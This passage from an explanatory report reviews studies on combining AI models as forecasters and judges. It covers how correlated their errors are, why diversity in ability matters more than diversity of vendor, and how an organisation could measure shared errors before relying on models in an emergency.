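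Results from forecasting are more encouraging. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and looked for pairs of weaker forecasters that beat the strongest one in their group. It used earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each forecaster. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one such pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster. But the study tried 1,121 pairs, about 70 per group, and someone choosing a pair in advance might not have picked one that did this well. Adding more models did not consistently help.

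A model can improve a group without being the best forecaster in it. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, 2026) tested every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination took one forecast each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and two from an open model that the researchers had trained further on forecasting questions. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out reduced the group's accuracy the most because its forecasts were least like those of the other leading models. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference because each could replace the other. The researchers work for a forecasting company, and they chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

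Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that they differ. In the study of judges, leading models from different companies had errors about as closely correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models did (0.40). *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences models and human readers picked out of texts. Even models that differed in company, country, size and whether the public could download them agreed with each other 2.6 times as much as the human benchmark, after allowing for where the sentences appeared. The task had no right answers, so this agreement is not shared error, but it suggests that models can be alike for reasons that these characteristics do not reveal.

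Differences in ability did more to reduce the correlation between judges' errors, which was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak models also make more mistakes. On the first set of pairs, the majority of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the second set, the eleven did better than those three, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

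### What nobody has measured for the newest models

The newest models tested in these studies are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. Those stronger models may be even less independent if errors keep becoming more correlated as accuracy improves. None of the studies asked models to weigh conflicting reports from interested sources, as the official must. Tieman and Markou also leave open whether choosing models that write differently would make a group more accurate.

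A government or company that expects to consult AI models in an emergency could measure their shared errors beforehand. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples, and their own methods needed about 100. The examples should come from the relevant field, because the correlation between the models' errors varies from task to task. The test would need repeating whenever one of the models is replaced.
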